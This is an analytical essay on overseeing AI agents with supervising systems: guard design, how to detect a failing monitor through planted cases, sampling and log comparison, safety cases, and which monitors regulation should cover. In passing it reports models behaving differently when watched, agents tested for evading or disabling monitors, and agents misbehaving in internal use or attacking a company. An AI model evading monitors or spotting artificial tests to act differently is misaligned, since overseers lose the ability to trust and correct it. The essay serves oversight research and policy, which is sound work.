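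The guard must not depend on AI to perceive the world either. A conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area because it can determine the drone's position without the AI. A guard for a self-driving car, however, usually has to rely on machine learning to recognise what is on the road. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Over 5.6 seconds its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified guard would have been unlikely to save her if it had checked the car's plans against the same data.

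Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the reactor, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if those limits fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest requirements. The middle layer makes shutdowns rare enough to tolerate, and AI could fill that role in other systems because the case for safety would not depend on it. For a bank's coding agent, an AI approver could be the middle layer and a fixed cap on deletions the last one, so any strict integrity level would apply to the cap.

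A designer can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer has to recognise other traffic. A company could similarly let its coding agent work on a copy of a database and have ordinary software check the result before any changes reach the original.

They worry that as models improve, developers will drop external checks in favour of guardrails inside the model. Such guardrails share the model's picture of the world and therefore its mistakes. Their scepticism comes partly from the view that language models have no real model of the world, which many researchers would dispute. But their main argument does not depend on that view, because even if a model understands the world quite well, there may be no way to prove that it will almost never fail.

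### Behaviour that no fixed rule covers

The main objection to simple guards is that much of what can go wrong with an AI agent depends on meaning, as Bloomfield and Rushby concede. When someone asks a model to rewrite a text, a guard may be unable to tell whether the person is improving their English or hiding plagiarism. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that designers cannot list all the ways an agent might fail, and that no single layer of enforcement will be enough, however well built. A rule catches only what its writer foresaw, so it seems that something capable has to judge the rest.

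According to the theorems in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a filter that is weaker than the model it protects cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. A small, simple filter may still stop most harmful prompts in practice, but tuning it cannot guarantee that it will stop them all.

Even the most capable AI model cannot enforce every policy perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. An algorithm can check whether a reply is longer than 500 words, but no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. To block every program that would run forever, a guard would therefore have to block infinitely many permitted programs too. The proof applies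 to any guard that runs on a computer, but it does not show how often a guard will be wrong in practice.

These results favour using conventional software to enforce limits that someone can state exactly, and a capable model for the rest. The model will probably prevent many accidents, but a company should not rely on it to prevent deaths.

### A guardrail without goals

In *Introducing LawZero*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio hopes to make the capable judge itself more trustworthy. He asks whether developers should keep building systems that imitate people, including their biases and capacity for deception, and proposes a *non-agentic* "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm. A supervising system with no goals has no reason to protect another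 AI system or hide what it knows.

In July 2026 LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case for this idea, written by a team under Bengio. In that paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none, where an event with probability *p* has odds *p* / (1 − *p*). It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the logarithm of the odds by a set threshold or more. The paper proves upper limits on the probability that training produces a predictor which, even with the guardrail, raises the odds of harm by more than an acceptable amount.

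The choice of threshold greatly affects which answers are blocked. Suppose one answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and another would raise it from 50% to 60%. The second answer adds far more risk, but it raises the natural logarithm of the odds by only about 0.4, compared with about 2.3 for the first. A threshold of 1 would therefore block the first answer and allow the second. A threshold of 0.1 would block both, but it would also block many more answers that are useful. The paper advises a cautious choice, to allow for errors in the estimates.

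The theorems improve on an informal argument, but they do not provide a miss rate for a working guardrail. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio in April for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice as in theory. They also think it may come too late, because the leading models are improving quickly and would be expensive to match.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* raises a more basic difficulty. Bengio and his colleagues have acknowledged that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. But a developer who has a trustworthy AI system that is just as capable and costs about as much to run may have little reason to use the untrusted one. One reason might be that a system that only makes predictions cannot do an agent's work, but according to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the same honest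 predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, developers might do better to replace their present agents than to supervise them.

Until then, a non-agentic guardrail would need most of the same precautions as any other supervising system. Even without goals to distort its judgement, it could learn the same errors as an agent trained on similar data. It would also need a safe state. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* notes that saying nothing can itself be risky, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action. The people who run the waterworks would still have to choose that action.

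## How can unintended behaviour in a supervising system be detected?

A cautious default protects the waterworks only if somebody notices that the supervising system has failed. This can be difficult because a broken monitor raises no alarms, just like a working monitor when nothing is wrong. If an approver blocks nothing for a week, the agent may have behaved well, or the approver may have begun to accept dangerous commands or been disconnected.

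There is no agreed way to detect unintended behaviour in a supervising system. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4). It drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and described best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring deployed AI systems as "nascent". One workshop participant asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on the market. Another was unsure what an organisation should do once it finds an anomaly.

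The NIST report records what practitioners said and wrote, and does not measure how well any method works. It covers monitoring by people and ordinary software as well as AI. Its review ended in June 2025, before OpenAI built its present system. But the gap probably remains. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress in AI had outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems.

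Several checks can reveal a failing supervisor. They find different faults, so a company that relies heavily on its supervisor will need more than one.

### Planting known bad cases

The most direct check is to give the supervising system a bad action on purpose. A test team could insert a command to delete a live database among those an approver checks, and have ordinary software discard it after the approver decides, so that it never runs. Anthropic ran a similar test on people when it swapped dangerous commands into its paid testers' sessions.

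A planted case takes the same route as real traffic, so it can expose a failure anywhere along the way. For example, the approver may have crashed or may refuse to give verdicts, or its alerts may go to someone who has left the company. In July, one planted case would have shown that nobody had switched on the monitors for OpenAI's cybersecurity test.

A complete failure shows up after very few tests. If an approver normally catches 80% of planted cases, the chance that it misses five in a row through bad luck is about 1 in 3,000. A gradual decline takes more tests to detect. If the catch rate falls to 60%, the approver would catch six cases out of ten on average, but an unchanged approver would catch six or fewer about 12% of the time. After 100 tests, a drop from 80 catches to 60 would be hard to mistake for chance.

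Recorded incidents are a good source of test cases for a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low in severity. However, OpenAI had designed the safeguards using what it learned from these failures, and it graded the misses itself. A company could get a fairer result by hiding some recorded incidents from the people who design the monitor.

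Planted cases don't show whether a monitor would catch kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought to plant. Companies can plant a wider range of cases, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI's tests include attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned another problem, Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people aim for it. If managers judge a monitoring team by how many planted cases its monitor catches, the team has reason to tune the monitor to those cases.

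### How many tests does a claim need?

Suppose an approver misses a share *p* of dangerous commands, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the machine that may cause one accident in 500 years, the target is an approver that misses at most 1 dangerous command in 500. To show that an approver meets this target, a company needs about 3 × 500 = 1,500 tests without a miss, and each miss raises the number of tests needed.

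| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| More than 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,100 |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

An approver has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, twice as good as the target requires, it will get through 1,500 tests without a miss only about 22% of the time. A company whose approver fails may therefore be tempted to run the whole test again. An approver that misses exactly 1 in 500 has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. Readers of the result therefore need to know how many times the company ran the test.

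The tests also have to be independent. A company could produce 1,500 cases by asking a language model for 50 variations on each of 30 scenarios. But if the approver tends to catch either all the variations on a scenario or none of them, the company has effectively run about 30 tests, which rule out only a miss rate above roughly 10%.

Even 1,500 independent tests may not represent the faults that occur in real use. Suppose the tests represent 95% of the dangerous commands that an agent proposes, and the approver misses 1 in 500 of those. If it misses half of the other 5%, its overall miss rate is about 1 in 37. More tests of the same kind would make the company more confident in the 1 in 500 figure without making that figure more accurate.

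The calculation also assumes that the models behave the same in tests as in real use. Rao and colleagues report that some AI systems seem to act differently when someone is monitoring them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how OpenAI was evaluating them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

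That study was about agents, but monitors are often the same kind of model. If its finding also holds for them, a test may be good for choosing between two monitors but may not reliably establish a miss rate of 1 in 500. A company can check how artificial its planted cases look by asking another model to pick them out of real traffic. If that model does better than chance, the monitor may be able to recognise them too.

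### Reading a sample of what the monitor allowed

People can also read a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm. A sample can reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody predicted, which planted cases cannot do.

Reviewing a sample of allowed actions estimates what fraction of them are bad, which depends on the agent as well as the monitor. If reviewers read 3,000 allowed actions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than 1 in 1,000 allowed actions is bad. They cannot conclude from this that the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 bad actions. If only 1 in 10,000 of the agent's actions is bad, a monitor that allowed everything would still pass this review about 74% of the time.

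Reviewers can find rare misses faster by concentrating on dangerous kinds of action. In the earlier example of a monitor that missed 20 bad actions in a million, suppose that 15 of the 20 are among the 10,000 allowed actions that changed a live system. Reviewers who sample only those 10,000 will read about 670 actions for each bad one they find, instead of about 47,000. They would never find the other five, so some of the sample should still come from the other allowed actions.

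The reviewers also have to recognise a bad action. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the right answers for live traffic are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. Deleting a file may look harmless until its owner asks for it a month later. OpenAI sends its own random 5% sample to another AI model. This is much cheaper than sending it to people, but the model could repeat the original mistake.

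### Comparing the monitor's records with other evidence

Ordinary logs can show whether the supervising system reviewed every action it should have. For example, if the system must approve each deletion an agent makes, and a database records 4,212 deletions by the agent in one day but the system has records of only 4,180 of them, then 32 ran without a verdict. Simple software can make this comparison, which can reveal a disconnected monitor, a lost message or a program that the agent started earlier and the supervising system never checked. The comparison can't detect a deletion that the system wrongly allowed, because that deletion appears in both records.

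The comparison also depends on complete and accurate logs. Rao and colleagues found that companies struggle to combine logs from systems spread over many machines. An agent with enough access might also change the logs, accidentally or deliberately. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. It makes sense to store a monitor's verdicts the same way.

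The number of alerts is also useful but ambiguous evidence. If alerts fall from 50 a day to 10, the agent may have improved or the monitor may have got worse. If the monitor still catches as many planted cases as before, the agent has probably changed.

A company can also run a second, different supervising system on the same traffic and have people read the cases on which the two disagree. The company can then use the overlap in the bad actions they caught to estimate how many both missed, as ecologists do to count fish in a lake. Suppose people confirm that the approver caught 80 bad actions and the second system caught 60, and that 48 of these were caught by both. The approver caught 48 of the second system's 60, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all bad actions, there were about 100 in total. The two systems found 92 between them, so both missed about eight.

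The estimate is too optimistic if the systems share a weakness. If both systems missed another 40 bad actions, the two lists would not change, but the true total would be 140, and the approver would have missed 43% of the bad actions instead of 20%. A second system with a different design, or one that reads different evidence, makes this error less likely, but the size of the error cannot be calculated from the two lists.

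### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt, tool or permission, for either the supervisor or the agent, is a reason to repeat the tests.

Testing an old monitor and its replacement on the same cases, and comparing the results case by case, can reveal changes that overall scores may not show. Suppose each monitor catches 950 of the same 1,000 planted cases. The new monitor may still miss 40 cases that the old one caught, and catch 40 that the old one missed. If those 40 new misses all involve payments, a bank would want to know before switching.

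The test cases also need replacing. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that models are getting better at detecting inconsistencies, so a newer model may easily identify a test as artificial even if earlier models did not.

Tests run only after a known change will miss unannounced changes. A supplier may update a rented model, or employees may start giving an agent a different kind of work. Participants in the NIST workshops struggled to keep up with suppliers' releases. Rao and colleagues list how often to re-evaluate and what should trigger it as open questions. In the meantime, a few planted cases every day would provide some protection.

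### Who supervises the supervisor?

All of these checks can fail too. If an AI system needs a supervisor, and the supervisor is another AI system, it seems the supervisor needs its own supervisor, and so on without end.

The computing required would not necessarily stop a company from building such a chain of monitors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. If a second monitor used 20% as much computing as the first, a third used 20% as much as the second, and so on without end, the whole chain would add only 25% to the computing used by the monitored models. However, if the models in a long chain are similar, they may all make the same mistakes.

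Each layer of checking should do a simpler job than the layer it checks. For example, an approver judges whether a user authorised an agent's deletion. A test program checks only whether the approver blocked the latest unauthorised deletion planted as a test. A timer then checks whether the test program has reported a success in the past hour, and restricts the agent to its sandbox if it hasn't. Engineers can understand and test a timer completely, so no further layer is needed. But neither the timer nor the test program can judge a real deletion. They show only that the approver is still passing its tests, which is weak evidence that it handles real deletions correctly if the tests are poor.

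Another option is to have people oversee the highest level of supervision. Help Net Security describes a rule that OpenAI adopted in August for alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Staff who receive one are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sensible default because staff who are still unsure must pause the activity.

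Too many alerts can also easily overload the person checking them. If an alert takes 15 minutes to check, one person can clear two in half an hour. If ten arrive together, the rule requires that person to pause the activities that triggered the other eight, some of which may be expensive training runs. After a few needless pauses, the person will be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for when human oversight can work. People need to have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is practical at that moment. An engineer alerted at 3 a.m. may have a complete transcript but be unable to make sense of it in time, or may not feel entitled to stop the company's largest training run.

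People also tend to accept what an automated system recommends even when there is evidence against it (*automation bias*). Gaube and colleagues list this among the reasons why oversight fails. People are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and they lose expertise when an AI system does most of the work. Productivity targets can also reward them for accepting its output quickly.

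The framework draws on earlier research and gives no figures for the size of these effects. Anthropic's experiment gives some idea, since its testers refused far fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Those testers judged an agent's commands directly. A person reviewing an approver's verdicts also knows what the approver decided, which may make them even less likely to disagree. Companies could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the verdict, though this would take longer and could not cover millions of actions.

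Adding more human overseers can help less than expected. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four examples and, in the hiring one, found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They also warn that weak oversight can create an illusion of control, and that overseers may get the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent.

These problems are worst when people try to repeat the supervisor's work in real time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this from *systemic* oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. An engineer who reads the weekly results of planted tests has a manageable amount to read and time to think, and doesn't have to judge each of the approver's verdicts to decide whether it should stay in use. The AI Act's rule on human oversight seems to allow this. The company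 would still need an automatic pause for failures that happen too quickly for a weekly review.

A third possibility is to use outside auditors, since a company may be reluctant to find fault with a monitor that its plans depend on. Business Standard reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose *embedded evaluations*, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. These include claims that the monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue inside the company, and that they are themselves trustworthy. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

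An auditor could use logs to test the claim about coverage and planted cases to test the claim about detection. It is less clear how to establish that a monitor deserves trust, since a monitor that was protecting an agent might behave perfectly in every test. Auditors also depend on the company for access. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that outside evaluations are often one-off. A single evaluation would not detect a decline in the monitor's performance a month later.

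None of the three answers is certain to end the regress. At some point, a limit on the agent, such as a cap on deletions, will reduce risk more than another check on the supervisor would, and a company should then put its effort into the limit.

### Safety cases

A safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI plans to require for its monitoring, starts with a main claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose a bank claims that at most 1 in 500 dangerous commands will get past its approver and reach the live payment system. It would have to show at least the following:

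- Every command goes through the approver. The evidence could be a comparison with the payment system's own logs.
- The approver catches dangerous commands. This takes about 1,500 independent tests without a miss.
- The tests resemble real faults. Recorded incidents and samples of live traffic could support this.
- A command cannot run if the approver gives no answer. Engineers can switch the approver off and see what happens.
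- Somebody will notice if the approver gets worse. Daily planted cases could provide the evidence.

Setting out the argument this way makes it harder to overlook a gap in one place because the evidence is strong in another. If 3% of dangerous commands bypass the approver, the main claim is wrong by a factor of about 15, even if the approver passes every test.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI's complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

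The Indian Express reports that the guidelines recommend developers monitor training live with high recall, meaning a low miss rate. An urgent alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the affected run before it does harm. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set blocking thresholds. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a coding agent already deployed in a bank or at OpenAI itself.

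Testing for "high recall" requires a specific number. A monitor with 80% recall misses one bad action in five. The 1 in 500 target and the 1,500 tests correspond to 99.8% recall.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it put more weight on the supervised model. It evaluates how monitorable a model is during training and again before deployment. It also evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

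A safety case for a monitor can fail even if the monitor stays the same. If a new agent writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor that caught nearly all of the old agent's misbehaviour may have much less evidence to work with.

OpenAI has since proposed a similar test for the whole industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity may indicate how capable a model is, but it does not show whether a monitor can catch that model's misconduct, so developers would have to rely mostly on the other evaluations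 to test this.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the September plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. Someone who didn't write the safety case should have the job of trying to refute it, because the people who write one usually want the project to go ahead and can easily collect evidence for each claim without looking hard for evidence against it.

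A safety case should also state what would make it lapse. The bank could decide in advance that its agent will return to the sandbox if the approver misses two planted cases in a week, or if either model changes and the bank has not yet repeated the tests. Without such a rule, the bank might keep relying on a safety case for an approver it no longer uses.

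## Which supervising systems should the requirements cover?

A safety case like the one for the bank's approver takes a lot of work, including about 1,500 tests and daily planted cases. It would make no sense to require all this for a model that only checks whether a chatbot is polite. A rule therefore needs a criterion for which supervising systems it covers, and there are at least five options.

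### Five possible tests

The *purpose test* covers a supervising system if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce harm. It comes from the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Its main advantage is that providers can apply it before anything goes wrong, because they know what they are trying to build, and can budget for testing from the start. It also puts the duties on companies that promise protection, whose customers often drop their own precautions because of those promises.

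The *harm test* covers a supervising system if its failure could lead to serious harm, whatever the system's purpose. It comes from the same definition, which covers only harm to people's health and safety or to property. A version for AI agents would have to include large losses of data and money, or it would leave out the bank's approver. The argument for the test is that the requirements exist to prevent harm, and a company cannot make a failure less dangerous by describing the product differently.

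Under the *reliance test*, the requirements would cover a supervising system if somebody has dropped, weakened or decided against another safeguard because of it. No provision of the AI Act uses such a test. The test adapts the reasoning of safety engineers, who set stricter requirements for a monitor the more risk reduction they claim for it.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands a year, and an engineer who reads every command stops 60 of them. The company then adds a monitor that catches only 40%. If the engineer keeps reading and the two make unrelated mistakes, 24 dangerous commands get through instead of 40. If the engineer stops reading, 60 get through. A monitor makes things worse when it replaces a safeguard that missed less, but it rarely does so when the company keeps its existing safeguards, unless the monitor's false alarms cause damage.

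The *authority test* would cover any supervising system that can by itself permit, block, change or direct what another AI system does. The test is an adaptation rather than an existing rule, although ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes a similar distinction between AI that can make automatic decisions in a safety system and AI that cannot. An inspector can often tell whether a system is covered by reading its software permissions, without predicting accidents or guessing at anyone's intentions. Authority matters because nobody gets a chance to correct a wrong decision that takes effect immediately.

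Under the *capability test*, the requirements would cover a supervising system if the system it supervises is above some level of capability. Laws such as SB 53 already use a threshold of this kind to decide which developers they apply to, and OpenAI uses one to decide what to monitor.

Using the supervised agent's capability to decide which monitors must meet requirements is a natural extension of the idea. A more capable agent can do more damage and, as Engels's games suggest, is probably harder to supervise. Developers already measure their models' capabilities.

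### The tests applied to six configurations

The table shows the results of applying the tests to one example of each configuration. Serious losses of data or money count as harm, and any frontier model counts as above the capability threshold. The answers are judgements, and some depend on the company's other safeguards.

| Supervising system | Purpose | Harm | Reliance | Authority | Capability |
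|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter that stops a frontier chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company would not release the chatbot without it | Yes | Yes |
| Action approver for a bank's coding agent, built on a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if engineers stop reading commands | Yes | Yes |
| After-the-fact reviewer of a frontier developer's own agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it replaces human review | No | Yes |
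| Orchestrator that plans routes for warehouse robots | No | Yes, if the robots have no collision stops | Yes, if the company left out collision stops because of it | Yes | No |
| Grader that scores answers to train a frontier model | Usually no | Only through the later model | Yes, if it replaces human graders or release tests | Indirect | Yes |
| Machine-stopping monitor on a warehouse robot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it replaces a fence | Yes | No |

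The choice of test makes little difference for the output filter and the action approver. The machine-stopping monitor is the clearest example of a safety device in the table, but a rule based only on capability would exclude it because a warehouse robot is not a frontier model. The other three configurations are harder to decide.

### An orchestrator with no safety purpose

Suppose a bank's orchestrator divides a database move between two subagents and tells one to delete the original before the other has finished copying it. Both subagents follow their instructions, and the approver may see only a properly authorised deletion. The orchestrator caused the loss, but the purpose test would exempt it because its purpose was to speed up the work.

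The harm and authority tests would both cover this orchestrator. Orchestrators are also worth including for a practical reason, because their mistakes are hard to reconstruct. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of the Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that spreads a task across thousands of specialised subagents, so that by the end no human can easily work out which decision led to which action.

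The authority test alone would cover too many systems. A student's coding agent directs other AI systems when it sends two subagents to repair a personal website, but it shouldn't need a safety case. It would make more sense to cover only systems that have authority over other AI systems and could cause serious harm.

An orchestrator that meets both conditions would also need different requirements than a monitor does. A miss rate means little for a system whose job isn't to look for bad actions. The orchestrator's maker could instead be required to record who requested each task, limit what the orchestrator can delegate, and send irreversible instructions through a separate check.

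### A grader whose mistakes surface later

A grader's errors harm nobody during training, but they can harm people later through the model it helps train. Suppose a grader scores ten million answers about medicines and wrongly rewards 50,000 of them. If the mistakes are random, they may largely cancel out. But if all 50,000 answers leave out the same dangerous drug interaction, the next model will probably learn to leave it out too, and a patient might be harmed a year later. By then it would be difficult to separate the grader's influence from that of the training data.

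A framework by Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, would still hold the developer responsible. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how it traces responsibility through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care after release. The choice of a grader belongs to the first two layers, so a delay before anyone is harmed would not excuse the developer. But the framework mainly helps assign responsibility for harm, and a regulator would still need a way to identify in advance which graders should be tested.

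The reliance test seems the most useful here. If the developer checks the finished model with tests that do not depend on the grader, those tests may reveal the grader's errors. But if the developer replaces its human graders with a model and uses the same model to score the release tests, there may be no other check to catch a systematic error, so the grader should have to meet strict requirements.

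The capability test would come too late, because the grader does its work before there is a finished model to measure. A regulator could instead use the amount of computing planned for the training run, since the developer has to know this roughly before the run starts.

### A monitor that no customer uses

Product laws usually begin to apply when a company sells a product or puts it into service, so they may never cover a monitor that a developer uses only on its own unreleased models. But internal use can still harm other companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally.

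The authority test would leave out most monitors of this kind, because they report on what an agent has already done. The harm test should include them, but much depends on how a law defines harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses the AI Act's duty on providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which depends on how "serious incident" is defined. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 that involved the software service RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. If companies cannot tell whether an incident that has already happened counts as serious, they will find it even harder to predict which monitor's failure would cause one.

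The capability test works well for internal monitors because it can apply even when there is no product or victim. But it treats all of a developer's monitors alike, including one that only checks the length of an internal chatbot's emails. A law could use capability to decide which developers must examine their internal monitoring, then use harm and reliance to decide which of their monitors need strong evidence.

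### Ways to avoid each test

The easiest way to avoid the purpose test is to relabel the product. A company could sell a model that blocks dangerous commands as a "workflow assistant" that saves users from interruptions. That description would be partly true, since fewer interruptions are a large part of the appeal of auto mode in Claude Code. The EU addresses this by considering everything a provider says about a product and by keeping harm as an alternative test.

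The harm test is harder to evade but can cover nearly every supervising system. It could cover a model that corrects the spelling in another model's medical leaflets, because changing "hypertension" to "hypotension" might lead a patient to take the wrong drug. To stay manageable, the rule would need thresholds for how severe and how likely the harm must be, and a list of which other safeguards count.

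Counting other safeguards in the harm test creates a loophole. A company could put five monitors on the same agent and claim that no single monitor matters, because the other four would still work if one failed. But if all five run on the same model, one blind spot may cause them all to fail together, so the harm test should apply to the monitors as a group unless the company can show that they fail independently.

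The reliance test depends on an honest account from the operator, who may claim that engineers still read every command. The regulator can partly check this against records. If an engineer approved 400 commands in a day and spent about a second on each, they were not reading them. The regulator could also ask what the operator would do if the monitor were unavailable for a week. An operator that would stop its agents relies on the monitor, and one that would keep them running should be able to show that they are safe without it. Regulators would have to repeat the test, because people may read every command in the first month and hardly any by the sixth.

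A company could get around the authority test by having the model recommend a decision and a person click "accept", so that formally the model decides nothing. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, so the click might add very little oversight. A better version of the test would measure how often the person disagrees with the model and check whether they have enough time to do so.

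The capability test gives companies a reason to move work to models below the threshold, and one case suggests they can do this quickly. In August, early evidence of Astra's hacking skills led OpenAI to restrict the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI was restricting itself, not evading a law, and some of the fall may reflect the move to new environments. The shift would be a concern if the other models could do similar damage under weaker monitoring.

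### Would requirements discourage monitoring?

The main objection to all five tests is that a company may decide not to have a monitor if having one means it must meet requirements. Suppose a small company expects a monitor to prevent $50,000 of losses a year and to cost $10,000 to run. The monitor is still worth buying if the law adds $20,000 of testing and paperwork, but not if it adds $60,000, in which case the company's agent will run with no check at all.

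The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes a related argument about privacy law in its comments to NIST. To detect attacks on an AI agent that processes insurance claims, a hospital needs detailed records of what the agent did, but those records may contain protected health information. A hospital that is unsure how much it may lawfully record has reason to record less. ICLE argues that this uncertainty raises the expected cost of monitoring, so firms invest too little in it. The effect is worst for smaller firms, which are less able to absorb the legal costs. Firms may also concentrate on the records that a law requires and neglect others that would reveal more about an agent's behaviour.

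ICLE cites a study which found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove about a third of apps out of the Google Play store. The study covered apps in general, and some of those that left may have had little value. ICLE's main objection is to unclear law rather than strict law. A company that knows which tests its monitor must pass can work out the cost and decide whether to proceed. ICLE recommends stable definitions, technical standards and legal safe harbours over prescriptive mandates. Its argument therefore counts against vague duties on monitors at least as much as against demanding ones.

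The objection also leaves out a common reason for buying monitors, which is to save time. A company whose approver prevents as many interruptions as OpenAI's will probably keep using it even if the law requires some testing. Companies that wanted a monitor only as an extra precaution are the most likely to go without one.

### What monitoring costs to run

Published computing costs vary a great deal. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites an increase of over 20% for the first version of Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, which filter what users send to Claude and what it replies. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the increase for that version at 23.7%, along with a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless questions. Anthropic also estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude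 3.5 Sonnet added about 25%.

As Srikumar and Nguyen also report, Anthropic has since reduced the cost of its classifiers to about 1%. Cunningham (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold reduction in computing compared with the team's own baseline, with refusals on 0.05% of real traffic. Most of the saving Srikumar and Nguyen describe comes from screening in layers, as OpenAI does. If a light check of all the traffic costs *a*, the full check costs *b*, and the light check flags a share *s* of the traffic, the total cost is

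*a* + *sb*.

For example, if the light check adds 0.5% to the computing, the full check adds 25%, and 2% of the traffic goes on to the full check, the two checks together add 0.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's monitoring, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which quickly discarded most of the regions that contained no object. A requirement to report the miss rate should apply to the whole sequence of checks, or a company could report only the rate of its best classifier.

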